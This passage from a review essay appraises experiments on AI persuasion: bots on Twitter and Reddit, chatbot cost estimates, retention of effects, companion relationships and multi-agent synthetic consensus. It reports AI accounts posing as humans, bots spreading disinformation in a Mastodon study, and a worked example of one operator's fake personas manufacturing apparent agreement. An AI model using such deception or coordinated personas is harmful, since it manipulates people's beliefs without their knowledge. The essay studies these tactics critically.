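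This design identifies causal effects much better than the Zurich comparison with humans, and it measures behaviour rather than a courtesy. But Twitter's data service returned incomplete lists of whom people followed, so the result on following covers at most 11,254 users, about 40% of the sample. The bots can't have caused this gap, because the lists were already incomplete before they began replying, whereas the AI comments on r/ChangeMyView might have caused deletions there. Still, the users with complete lists may not be typical.

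More recently, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested an even milder intervention in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*. They gave Reddit users a symbolic award worth a dollar and observed the users' later behavior. The 2,442 subjects were fairly inexperienced users of 12 forums for advice and general knowledge. Some received an award from an apparently human account that opened with "Hi, Reddit stranger", others from an account that opened with "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message then praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery. With a control group that received nothing, this made nine conditions of 263 to 275 users each.

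In the 12 hours after an award, none of the groups posted significantly more than the control group. Users who won a bot's lottery posted less (p = 0.027) and wrote fewer words in total (p = 0.009). Users were more likely to reply privately to the "human" account than to the bot. When a "human" praised a user's moral integrity, the user's later contributions received more votes (p = 0.048).

With nine conditions and about a dozen outcomes, some results could easily be significant by chance. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for this but reported uncorrected p-values, and they acknowledge that the result for moral praise is not significant under a stricter test. The lottery result is also shaky, because its p-value of 0.009 is too high to pass a standard correction for a single outcome. With eight treatments compared against one control group, that correction would require the smallest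 p-value to be below 0.05 / 8, or 0.00625.

The lack of a positive effect is also hard to interpret. Activity on Reddit comes in bursts that could hide a small effect, and the researchers don't know who saw the award, except for people who wrote back. The results were more positive when they looked only at those people, and they suggest that this subset offers higher internal validity. I think its internal validity is probably lower, because people who send a thank-you note may be more active that day anyway, and the control group has no equivalent subset.

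The Twitter bots recommended a news account and the Reddit accounts sent a sentence of praise. Neither experiment tested an argument, so their small effects don't contradict the large effects from a nine-minute conversation. The experiments do show that brief contact from a bot has little effect on somebody who is busy with something else.

### Borrowing the look of a platform

Researchers can also use a familiar platform but recruit people who know they are in a study. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) did this in Hebrew on the messaging service Telegram. Its main experiment randomly assigned 200 participants to a human or a GPT-4 partner, and to either a live chat or paragraphs written in advance. Before and after the chat or reading, participants answered five yes-or-no questions on Israeli policy, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat.

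The chats were freer than those in most survey experiments. Either side could send several messages in a row, and there was no limit on length. A second model shortened each of the bot's messages and adjusted its style to match the participant's. Participants knew whether their partner was a bot.

| Partner | Format | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Chat | 23.6% |
| GPT-4 | Chat | 19.2% |
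| Human | Paragraphs | 21.2% |
| GPT-4 | Paragraphs | 18.4% |

None of the differences were statistically significant. Each group had 50 people answering five questions, and the two chat groups differed by 11 answers out of 250.

Havin and Kleinman conclude that AI agents can effectively shift opinions, partly because the confidence intervals for all four percentages exclude zero. But the share of changed answers can't be negative, and people sometimes answer the same question differently for no particular reason. Without a group that had no contact with anyone, it isn't clear how many of the changes were due to persuasion. The pattern of changes is better evidence. People tended to switch more often when they had started out disagreeing with their partner, especially in the chats, which suggests some real influence of unknown size.

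In *Sleeper Social Bots*, Doshi, Novacic and colleagues (2024) put bots on a small social network they had built, a private server running Mastodon, a Twitter-like program. Some descriptions of the work could suggest that the bots were on a public platform. College students spent 20 minutes on the server discussing an invented California ballot measure to ban social media accounts for children under 13.

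The bots were more agentic than the Zurich accounts. Each had a 100-word persona and ran GPT-4 Turbo in a loop that read the latest 30 or so posts, dealt with any notifications, reasoned about what to do, and posted, replied, liked or followed. The bots could answer students who argued with them. Typically, five bots took part alongside five members of the research team. Doshi and colleagues report preliminary findings that students failed to identify the bots, and that the bots adapted their arguments and spread disinformation effectively.

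The demonstration can't show much about persuasion, because the bots told only falsehoods against the measure while the human facilitators made only true statements in favor of it. If a student changed sides, the cause could have been the bots, the falsehoods or the arguments against the measure. One of the supposed falsehoods was that the measure would end anonymity on social media. The measure's text required every account to be associated with personal identification, so a student could have reached that conclusion without a bot.

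### A message has to arrive before it can persuade

Unlike a survey experiment, a live platform doesn't guarantee that anybody reads the message. Chen and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, use a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller: a person has to receive a message before they can accept it. In its simplest form,

average effect = share who receive the message × effect on those who receive it

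If a conversation moves people by 9 points but only one targeted person in a hundred has that conversation, the average effect among those targeted is 0.09 points. This explains why field experiments often find no effect. When only a tenth of the treatment group notices the treatment, the average effect shrinks to a tenth, and researchers need about a hundred times as many people to detect it.

Chen and colleagues first measured acceptance in a survey experiment with 5,198 people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately. About a month later, each effect was 5 points. It made no difference whether the chatbot claimed to be human. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people, they compared a newer model with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues and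 again found no advantage for the chatbot.

Then they estimated the cost of getting people to receive the message. They advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms, first offering people no payment and then a $1 reward, and worked out the price of recruiting people through the survey company Prolific. For the video, they used the price of YouTube ads that viewers can't skip. Dividing the cost of each contact by its lasting effect gives the cost per person persuaded.

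| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta recruits | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta recruits paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

A chatbot conversation costs around 50 to 75 times as much as an ad view. It comes out cheaper per person persuaded only because Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its survey effect in the real world and that the ad would keep 1% (third column). The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked about the ad. They chose it over the median of 14%, citing the minimal effects of most real campaigns. They acknowledge that assuming 100% for the chatbot could overstate its efficacy, especially since people recruited on Prolific engaged with it more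 than people recruited on Meta.

The conclusion depends heavily on that choice. At these prices, the cost per person persuaded by the ad is $1 divided by the share of the effect that survives. At 1% it is $100, and at the experts' median of 14% it is about $7. The ad becomes cheaper than every version of the chatbot once just over 2% of its effect survives. The calculation is stronger evidence that receiving a message matters than that chatbots persuade people cheaply.

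Scale is another obstacle for the chatbot. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the US, so persuading 5% of them would yield 5,500 people. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the paid offer, and 73 of them said at least two things to the chatbot, fewer than one in a hundred. By the same assumptions, showing the offer to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million viewers and persuade about 21,000, even at the 1% discount. (Chen and colleagues call these "votes", but what they measured was agreement with a policy.)

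Better models lower the cost per person persuaded only in proportion to their larger effect. In the 2026 benchmark by some of the same researchers, newer models raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 points instead of 13. If the same fraction of that effect lasted, the cost of persuading one person through conversation would fall from $74 to about $47. A cheaper way to start the conversation could save far more.

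An agent on a live platform may reach people more easily than a chatbot that needs ads to bring them in, because it can reply in a thread they are already reading. On r/ChangeMyView, the AI accounts replied to people who had asked for counterarguments and so were very likely to read them. Chen and colleagues note that flooding social media might prove more cost-effective than the chatbots they studied. But the operator has other costs, such as replacing banned accounts, and uninvited replies are easy to ignore. In the Twitter experiment, the bots received 241 replies over two weeks. If the three groups were equal in size, that is at most about 13 replies for every 1,000 people the bots were assigned to contact.

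Those estimates also assign the whole cost of recruiting a person to a single conversation. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them, although keeping people engaged for that long would also cost more.

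## Repeated contact over days and weeks

An agent that stays on a platform can return to the same person, which the AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView almost never did. "Extended interaction" can mean more turns in one chat, several chats on different days, or a lasting relationship with one persona. A companion app involves all three, but they are different treatments, and evidence about one doesn't apply to the others.

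What a persuader says in each turn seems to matter more than the number of turns, although more turns give a persuader room to say more. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 comparison of AI and human persuaders, an AI limited to writing at human length and speed averaged 6.4 turns and an unconstrained AI averaged 6.5, yet the limited AI moved opinion by 4.2 points less. Coached debaters did as well as the limited AI in only 4.7 turns.

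The effects of repeated conversations might add up, level off or provoke resistance. If one conversation moves someone by 10 points, a second might bring the total to 20, add nothing because it repeats what they have already heard, or irritate them enough to undo some of the first effect. The result depends partly on how much of the first effect remains when the second conversation begins.

### What is left of one conversation

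Retention is the share of an immediate opinion change that remains at a later measurement. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that 36% of the effect remained for one set of chats and 42% for another. In the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, 38% remained.

The 2026 comparison has a much longer follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments rated the same issues again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations (median 10).

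| Persuader | Effect right after (points) | Effect at follow-up (points) | 95% interval at follow-up | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

The AI's lead over humans shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. The retention shares are imprecise, especially for humans, whose remaining effect could easily be zero. For the AI, the interval runs from about 3% to 26%. Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister this follow-up, and about three in ten participants didn't return, although return rates were similar whether participants had talked to an AI or a human.

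The effect on donations persisted even less. Right after the conversation, the AI raised giving to Save the Children by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus. When participants got a new £1 bonus and the same choice about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the professional canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

The two opinion follow-ups also suggest that forgetting slows down. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, only 0.4¹⁰, or about one ten-thousandth, would be left after ten months. An effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about 0.001 points, but Hackenburg and colleagues found 1.9 points. The different models and issues used in the experiments can hardly explain such a large gap. More likely, most of the effect disappears early and a small remainder lasts.

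In a much smaller experiment, the effect did not fade over two weeks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 to 9. For four of the acts, participants then spent five minutes with a chatbot that argued for leniency if they had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if below 5. For the other four, they chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of them rated the acts again.

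Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the chat and to 6.81 at the follow-up. The second drop was not statistically significant, and ratings of the control acts fell by the same 0.17 in that time, although the abstract describes the effects as growing stronger over the two weeks. Subtracting the change in the control ratings leaves an effect of 0.47 both times, equivalent to about 6 points on a 0 to 100 scale.

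Some of that 0.47 could be regression to the mean. People who rate an act unusually high tend to rate it lower the next time, even without a chatbot. The chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale from the participant's initial rating, whereas the control acts had an average rating near the middle to begin with. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out. They also raise the possibility that AI persuasion outlasts human influence, but a sample of 47 people from one university's mailing lists and online advertisements is weak evidence for that. The persuasive chats all took place in one sitting, each about a different act, so the experiment measures retention rather than repeated contact.

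### Several conversations with the same people

Studies in this area often use the same participants more than once, but usually for convenience. The opinion experiments in the 2026 comparison include 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, or about four each. Within each experiment, every session covered a different issue, so one conversation couldn't build on another.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 770 Italian adults who each had four conversations with an AI model, a week apart, in spring 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Mistral. Each person kept the same model and topic for all four conversations, discussing climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. Every conversation lasted ten turns. The program added hidden instructions to the participant's messages, telling the model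 to point out fallacies in the participant's opening argument, keep its replies to about 100 words, and never let the participant change the subject. On-screen cards encouraged participants to push back by asking for details, giving counterarguments or questioning the model's certainty.

After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how much it had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original arguments. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity related to the topic.

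These measures make accumulation hard to detect. Someone who reports a change of 30 four weeks in a row might have moved four times, or might have moved once and be reporting the same change each week. The rating also doesn't record which way they moved. There is no control group, since all 770 people talked to a model about their topic.

Dropout is an even bigger problem for studying resistance. Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four conversations, and 770 of those passed the quality checks. People who found the model tiresome or pushy could simply stop coming. The released files cover only the 770, although the researchers had collected 1,367 other complete conversations. Comparing the early conversations of people who left with those of people who stayed might reveal more about resistance than the four ratings do.

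Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested whether repeated conversations with a chatbot helped people judge news on their own. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to talk them out of their mistakes, and then judged new items alone. Discussing items with the chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% on average, but this figure doesn't show whether the chatbot became more or less persuasive over the month.

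The researchers removed the six items that the AI got wrong in testing, so the experiment can't show whether people would have deferred to a chatbot that was often mistaken. Participants don't seem to have learned much from the AI's arguments. Their accuracy on new items without its help was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. Each unaided test had only four new items per person, so the size of that decline is uncertain.

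### A lasting relationship with one persona

The largest trial of a lasting AI relationship is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity as it writes. Adding the vector made the model warmer and more likely to claim feelings and experiences of its own, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Each participant talked with one of five versions throughout.

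The study also randomized the conversation topic and the model's memory, both of which are relevant to persuasion. Half the participants discussed personal and emotional subjects, while the other half debated UK policy with an AI that argued for a proposal. Separately, half had a model that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the rest had one that started afresh each day.

The warm versions were more engaging at first, but their advantage over the cold versions fell from 11 points to 4 by the twentieth session, as people got a little bored with the warm AI and came to like the cold one more. Participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations, a sign of attachment, rose during the month with every version and was 6 points higher with the warm ones. Most of that rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may reflect the ending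 more than a steadily deepening bond.

Participants found the AI about equally likeable, engaging and helpful whether or not it could remember past conversations, even though they noticed the difference. They rated its apparent memory at 83.6 out of 100 when it had one and 33.0 when it didn't. Memory might still help an agent choose its arguments, which these ratings don't measure.

The trial also measured whether users believed that AI systems are really conscious and have feelings, a belief that concerned neither the relationship nor the user's own life. After the month, users of the warm versions scored 4.9 points higher on this measure than users of the cold versions. In a separate trial of 1,506 people who had only one session, the difference was 0.9 points and not statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the change requires repeated interaction.

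The timing of the questions could also explain the result. People in the month-long trial answered at the end of their final session, whereas those in the single-session trial answered a month after their only contact with the AI. If a single session raised the belief by 2.2 points and 40% of that remained a month later, the result would have been the same 0.9. Kirk and colleagues also didn't assign people to the two trials at random. To separate accumulation from forgetting, they would have needed to ask some of the single-session group right after the session.

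The political conversations are closer to the persuasion in the survey experiments, and participants rated their support for the policy before and after each debate. But they chose from 25 topics, so someone could spend the month discussing many policies once each rather than one policy repeatedly. The trial also included weekly conversations about moral dilemmas and about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, but Kirk and colleagues leave those results to a separate manuscript.

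A persona that people grow attached to may not be the best persuader. In tests, the model's rate of agreement with its user rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest, though both settings were more extreme than any in the trial. An AI that mostly endorses what people already think is poorly suited to changing their minds. The operator could instruct a warm model to disagree on one chosen issue, but the disagreement might make it less appealing.

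People who already use AI companions can become attached to a new chatbot fairly quickly. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions talk once a week with an unfamiliar, generic chatbot. From the third week, participants began to see it more as they saw their own companions. About a quarter of the participants dropped out over the four weeks, and those who disliked the new chatbot may have been more likely to leave. The study did not measure whether the chatbot could change participants' opinions.

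### When separate effects would add up

A simple model shows how much depends on retention. Suppose that each session adds d points and that a share r of the accumulated effect survives until the next session. Just after the second session, the total is d + dr. After the third it is d + dr + dr², and after n sessions it is

total = d(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

As n grows, rⁿ shrinks toward zero and the total approaches a ceiling of d / (1 − r). The value of r depends on the time between sessions. With d = 10, the model gives these totals:

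| Time between sessions | r | After 2 sessions | After 4 sessions | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About ten months | 0.14 | 11.4 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| One month | 0.4 | 14.0 | 16.2 | 16.7 |
| One week | 0.8 | 18.0 | 29.5 | 50.0 |

The top two rows use the measured retention figures. The last row is an extrapolation that uses 0.8 because that weekly rate leaves about 40% after four weeks. On these numbers, weekly conversations could achieve far more than monthly or annual ones. Annual conversations are barely better than a single one, and monthly conversations get most of their extra benefit from the second session.

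For daily sessions, the same reasoning gives an r of about 0.97 and a ceiling of about 333 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Effects must level off before that, because people can move only so far and persuaders run out of new things to say. Hackenburg and colleagues found a possible sign of this in the 2026 comparison, where the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed and 3.7 among those who started out fairly favorable. They suggest that people who already agreed may have had less room to change.

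Constant retention is also doubtful, and assuming it may lead the model to underestimate the total effect. If forgetting slows down, old sessions keep contributing. After eleven monthly sessions, the latest would contribute 10 points and the one before it 4. If each of the nine older sessions still contributed at least 1.4 points, the total would be at least 26.6, well above the model's ceiling of 16.7. This estimate combines retention figures from two sets of experiments and depends heavily on the figure used for the older sessions. With 3% retention, the low end of the interval, the total would be 16.7.

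Sessions may also differ in their effects. In exploratory results that need a larger sample, *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found that dialogues in which people argued against their own side seemed to have delayed but more durable effects on how they saw their opponents, while arguing for their own side softened attitudes immediately. The effects of a series of different conversations could therefore accumulate in a way that no single pair of values for d and r describes.

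The model also leaves out resistance, since every session adds the same positive amount. None of these studies randomly assigned people to one or several persuasive sessions on the same issue and then compared their opinions at the same time. In a fairly simple experiment that did this, two groups would talk with the AI about an issue today, but only one would also have talked with it about that issue a month earlier. With d = 10 and r = 0.4, the two-session group should end up 4 points further toward the AI's position. A smaller lead would suggest that the effects level off, and if that group ended up behind, the second conversation would have provoked resistance.

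## Several AI agents around one person

An operator with many accounts can create synthetic consensus by making them agree, so that many people seem to hold the same view. In experiments so far, groups of AI agents have made people feel more pressure than single agents have, but the evidence that groups also change more minds is weak.

### Argument and apparent agreement

A group can influence someone both through its arguments and through the number of people who seem to agree. These effects usually occur together, because five people who favour a bus lane tend to give more reasons than one person does. To separate them, researchers have to keep the arguments fixed and vary only the number of speakers.

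Apparent agreement can influence a person in two ways. Informational influence means treating other people's views as evidence about what is true, as when a swimmer sees everyone else leave the water and gets out too. Normative influence means going along with others to fit in, as when somebody praises a dull film because their friends loved it. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), a study of how groups of language models solve problems together, credits the distinction to the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard (1955). Normative influence may change only what a person says in front of the group, whereas informational influence should also show up in a private survey.

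Synthetic consensus can exploit both. Suppose that one operator runs five accounts on the neighbourhood forum, posing as a florist, a baker, a courier, a café owner and a pharmacist. The shopkeeper, who worries that a bus lane will disrupt her deliveries, reads a comment from each of them saying that deliveries carried on as normal after their own street got a bus lane.

Suppose traders are twice as likely to report normal deliveries if bus lanes are harmless as if they cause trouble. If the shopkeeper starts at even odds, five independent reports should move her to 2⁵ = 32 to 1, or 97% confidence that the lane is harmless. A single honest report should move her only to 2 to 1, or 67%. The operator would have written the same comments whatever the truth, so they should leave her at 50%, but she mistakes them for five independent reports. Even if she isn't convinced, she may decide not to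 complain about the lane to avoid annoying five neighbours.

### The same arguments from one, three or five agents

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, came closest to isolating the effect of apparent agreement among the agents. They had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents, and told them in advance how many to expect. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. The researchers wrote the main arguments beforehand and used the same ones in every condition. A single agent presented them all, while groups of three or five took turns.

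When the agents disagreed with the participants, people who faced three agents moved 0.51 points toward the agents' side on a six-point scale, while people who faced one agent moved 0.16 points away. The gap is equivalent to about 13 points on a 0 to 100 scale, more than the 9.4-point average effect of a conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. But with around 30 people per group, the 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly 4 to 22 points. The number of agents significantly affected opinion change on only one of the two topics.

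Five agents did not move people significantly more than one. Song and colleagues suggest that people resisted because unanimous disagreement from five agents felt like a threat to their freedom of choice. That could be right, but they report no significant difference in opinion change between three agents and five, so the experiment doesn't establish that adding the last two backfired. In written answers about the agents that disagreed with them, 18% of people with one agent said they had changed their minds at least somewhat, compared with 29% with three and 37% with five.

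The results on pressure are more consistent. One person reported feeling pressure to agree with a lone agent, compared with four people who faced three agents and six who faced five. A participant in the five-agent group compared the agents to a high school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". Ratings of normative influence also rose with the number of agents, while ratings of informational influence did not differ significantly. In each group, about a third of participants found the opposing arguments convincing.

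Some of this pressure may have come from the host, another AI agent that ran the discussion. Two participants in the three-agent group said the host had pointed out that the other agents all agreed. A crowd on a forum has no host to point out agreement, although a count of likes might have the same effect.

### Unanimous opposition and a lone dissenter

In April 2026, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, reported an experiment that varied how a group of agents divided. They recruited 127 people in the UK and US through Prolific and gave each a group chat with three agents running on GPT-4o. Participants consented and knew that the agents were AI. Lee and Lee randomly assigned them to three arrangements:

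- Majority: all three agents opposed the participant throughout.
- Minority: one agent opposed the participant and two took the participant's side.
- Diffusion: the chat began like the minority arrangement, but one supportive agent changed sides in the third cycle and the other in the fourth.

Each person discussed one factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and one value judgment, such as whether restaurant customers must always leave a tip. They rated their opinion from −50 to +50 before the chat and after each of four cycles of messages.

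Lee and Lee's main result is about absolute change, or how far people moved in either direction. On factual statements, people moved further in the majority arrangement than in the diffusion arrangement after every cycle, with standardized differences of 0.68 to 1.06 (the difference divided by the typical spread between people, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large). They also moved further than in the minority arrangement after the last two cycles, with standardized differences of 0.67 and 0.75. On value judgments, the arrangement made no detectable difference.

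Persuasion needs a direction, however. A participant who becomes 20 points more certain that koalas are bears, after three agents have denied it, adds as much to absolute change as one who moves 20 points the other way. The coefficients that Lee and Lee publish for their statistical models make it possible to work out both measures, averaged over the four cycles:

| Topic | Arrangement | Absolute change (points) | Net change toward the opposing side (points) |
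|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statement | Majority | 31 | 12 |
| Factual statement | Minority | 24 | 13 |
| Factual statement | Diffusion | 18 | 3 |
| Value judgment | Majority | 11 | 4 |
| Value judgment | Minority | 11 | −2 |
| Value judgment | Diffusion | 11 | −5 |

On factual statements, three opposing agents moved people no further toward the agents' side than one did. People's ratings changed by about 7 points more in absolute terms in the majority arrangement than in the minority arrangement, but slightly more than half of that extra movement was away from the agents. These net figures are imprecise, and Lee and Lee found no reliable differences between arrangements within either type of topic. The experiment also had no group that rated the statements repeatedly without talking to agents, so some of the movement may be people changing their guesses when asked again.

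On factual statements, 46% of people switched sides at least once in the majority arrangement, compared with 37% in diffusion and 26% in the minority arrangement. This gives a little more support to the idea that a majority is persuasive. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.14), but an experiment of this size would miss real differences that large more than half the time.

Participants' written explanations suggest why unanimity could fail to persuade. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a workshop paper on the same participants, reports that repetitive or scripted-sounding agents led people to suspect coordinated pressure and hold on to their views. Some participants dismissed the agents on their own side as "yes-men" and gave more credit to the dissenter, which seemed independent. Agents that changed sides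 without explanation also aroused suspicion. The workshop paper says that the minority arrangement changed opinions least, but the fuller results don't support this, because the diffusion arrangement had the lowest average on both measures for factual statements.

An operator's accounts may therefore look coordinated if they all agree. They might look more natural if a few raised objections and then conceded, although a simple version of this brought no benefit in the diffusion arrangement.

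The experiment is a poor test of whether one honest commenter would weaken the influence of a majority of AI agents. In Solomon Asch's conformity studies, which Lee and Lee cite, the pressure of a majority weakened when even one other person sided with the participant. Lee and Lee's participants started with either no allies or two. People in the diffusion arrangement did have one ally against two opposing agents, but only in the third cycle, just after another ally had changed sides.

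Of the judgments tested in this experiment, the value judgments are closest to political belief, and the arrangement of agents had little effect on them. Lee and Lee chose value topics on which people were unlikely to hold extreme views, so entrenched partisans might be even harder to move. But political disagreements also involve obscure facts, such as whether a bus lane slows deliveries, and an apparent majority may have more influence on those.

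### Groups that were paid to agree

Agents can also shape what a group settles on without trying to persuade anyone. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment with 127 consenting participants from universities in China. (Lin Chen, the first author, had no part in the tuition experiments by Chen, Kalla and colleagues.) Groups of 24 played a description game for 40 rounds. In each round, the platform paired every player with a random partner and showed everyone the same abstract shape made from puzzle pieces. Each player described it in one English sentence, saw the partner's sentence, and earned more money the more alike the two sentences were.

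The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can interpret images. Consensus strength is the average similarity in meaning among all 24 players' sentences in the last round.

| Agents | Humans | Consensus strength | Pairs consisting of two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 24 | 0.695 | 0% |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.75 | 1% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | 10% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.59 | 24% |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | 55% |

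Chen, Liu and colleagues interpret this as three regimes, in which a few agents adapt to the humans and help them agree, a moderate number work against them, and a large number lead the humans to adopt the agents' way of describing the shape. The human-led group described a sitting rabbit, while the group with 18 agents listed triangles and squares. With eight or more agents, humans also moved significantly further toward the agents' initial wording than agents moved toward the humans'.

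Judging by the participant numbers, there was only one group for each share of agents, so the evidence for the three regimes comes from five groups. People in a group copy one another, so a single catchy description in an early round could change the outcome for all 24 players. The reported p-values, many below 0.001, don't measure how much a second group with the same number of agents would differ from the first. The recovery at 75% is also partly an effect of the measure, because more than half of the pairs in that group consisted of two agents, and agents running on the same model wrote similar sentences before the game began.

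Chen, Liu and colleagues also varied the agents' behaviour in groups with eight agents. Agents told to borrow their partners' wording had no significant effect on consensus strength, but the ratio of their influence on the final descriptions' ideas to their influence on the wording was 0.34, against 0.60 for agents without special instructions. Agents told to keep their own wording reduced consensus by 9.6% but gained more influence over the group's ideas, raising the ratio to 1.30. Replacing the model with a smaller one, which was less consistent from round to round, raised consensus from 0.534 to 0.725. Each comparison again used one group per version.

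The game shows how agents could spread a name or a slogan, because people adopt such conventions mainly to match others. It is much weaker evidence about political belief. The players had no prior stake in the shape and no correct description to find, and the researchers paid them to agree. Both groups converged strongly, but people in the group with 18 agents agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with three agents did. They had learned what to write without coming to like it, which looks more like normative than informational influence.

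### Opinions passed across a grid

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) used the factual, non-political question of whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. The May 2026 experiment arranged 25 statements in a 5×5 grid, for example with 14 answering yes and 11 answering no. A participant saw the statements at one position and its immediate neighbours, chose the one the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it to reflect the group's likely view. The new statement replaced the old one at that position. Another participant then did the next step, and this continued until every position had changed eight times.

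One grid used 200 people, another used 100 people and 100 responses from the model Grok-4-Fast, and a further set used only the model. The human participants consented to the study, but the researchers didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written the statements.

Gaubert and colleagues had another model label each statement as yes (1), no (−1) or neutral (0), and measured polarization as the variance of these labels:

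polarization = average of (label − average label)²

The score is 1 when a grid is split evenly between yes and no, and 0 when everybody agrees. A starting split of 14 to 11 scores 0.99. By the end, the score had fallen to 0.45 for the human grid, 0.20 for the mixed grid, and an average of 0.36 for the all-AI grids.

The researchers suggest that AI participants may help people find common ground, but they call the findings preliminary, and the all-AI results support that caution. They ran the human and mixed grids once each and the all-AI grid 21 times. The interval around the all-AI average implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs. If grids with people vary as much, a gap of 0.25 between two single runs could easily be due to chance.

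A low polarization score can also mean that one side has disappeared from the conversation, rather than that people have found common ground. In the mixed grid, only "yes" and neutral statements remained, so a variance of 0.20 means that 18 of the 25 positions held one kind and seven held the other. A successful propaganda campaign would produce the same pattern.

Participants guessed the group's view of red meat rather than reporting their own, and a person can correctly judge that a group has come to support a claim while thinking the claim is nonsense. This instruction affected the AI's results, at least. When Gaubert and colleagues asked the model for its own opinion instead, polarization in the all-AI grids ended at 0.57 rather than 0.36.

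### When people know the agents are AI

An "AI" label should matter more for several agents than for a single persuader. Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that one chatbot persuaded people equally well whether or not it claimed to be human, and its arguments were equally good either way. But agreement among several agents is informative only if they are independent, and people have good reason to doubt that AI agents are. The flat ratings of informational influence in Song and colleagues' experiment fit this explanation. Participants felt the social pressure of a group but didn't treat its agreement as more evidence.

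AI accounts posing as people could have the informational influence that labelled agents lack, so experiments with labelled agents may understate the effect of synthetic consensus. None of the group experiments here randomly varied whether people knew the agents were AI, so the size of the difference is unknown.

In the description game, Chen, Liu and colleagues told players that any partner might be a human or an AI. Afterwards, each player reviewed nine of their own exchanges, guessed whether each partner was a human or an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's sentence. Their willingness was 0.46 points lower on a five-point scale when they thought the partner was an AI. Prejudice against AI may not be the reason, since a dull list of triangles could both lead players to guess that an AI wrote it and make them less willing to adopt it.

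In the group with 18 agents, the preference reversed, and players were 0.88 points more willing to adopt sentences from partners they took for AI. The paper interprets this as resistance giving way to conformity. But the result comes from six people, who had also spent 40 rounds being paid to match partners that were mostly AI.

### Mock feeds

Agents in a group chat address the participant directly, whereas posts on a social feed mostly address nobody in particular, and a person scrolling past can ignore them. An experiment on synthetic consensus in a feed would need human participants, several coordinated AI accounts, and a measure of opinion with a suitable control group. Each available study lacks at least one of these. Doshi and colleagues' Mastodon experiment placed several AI accounts among students, but the bots differed from the human facilitators both in which side they argued and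 in how honest they were.

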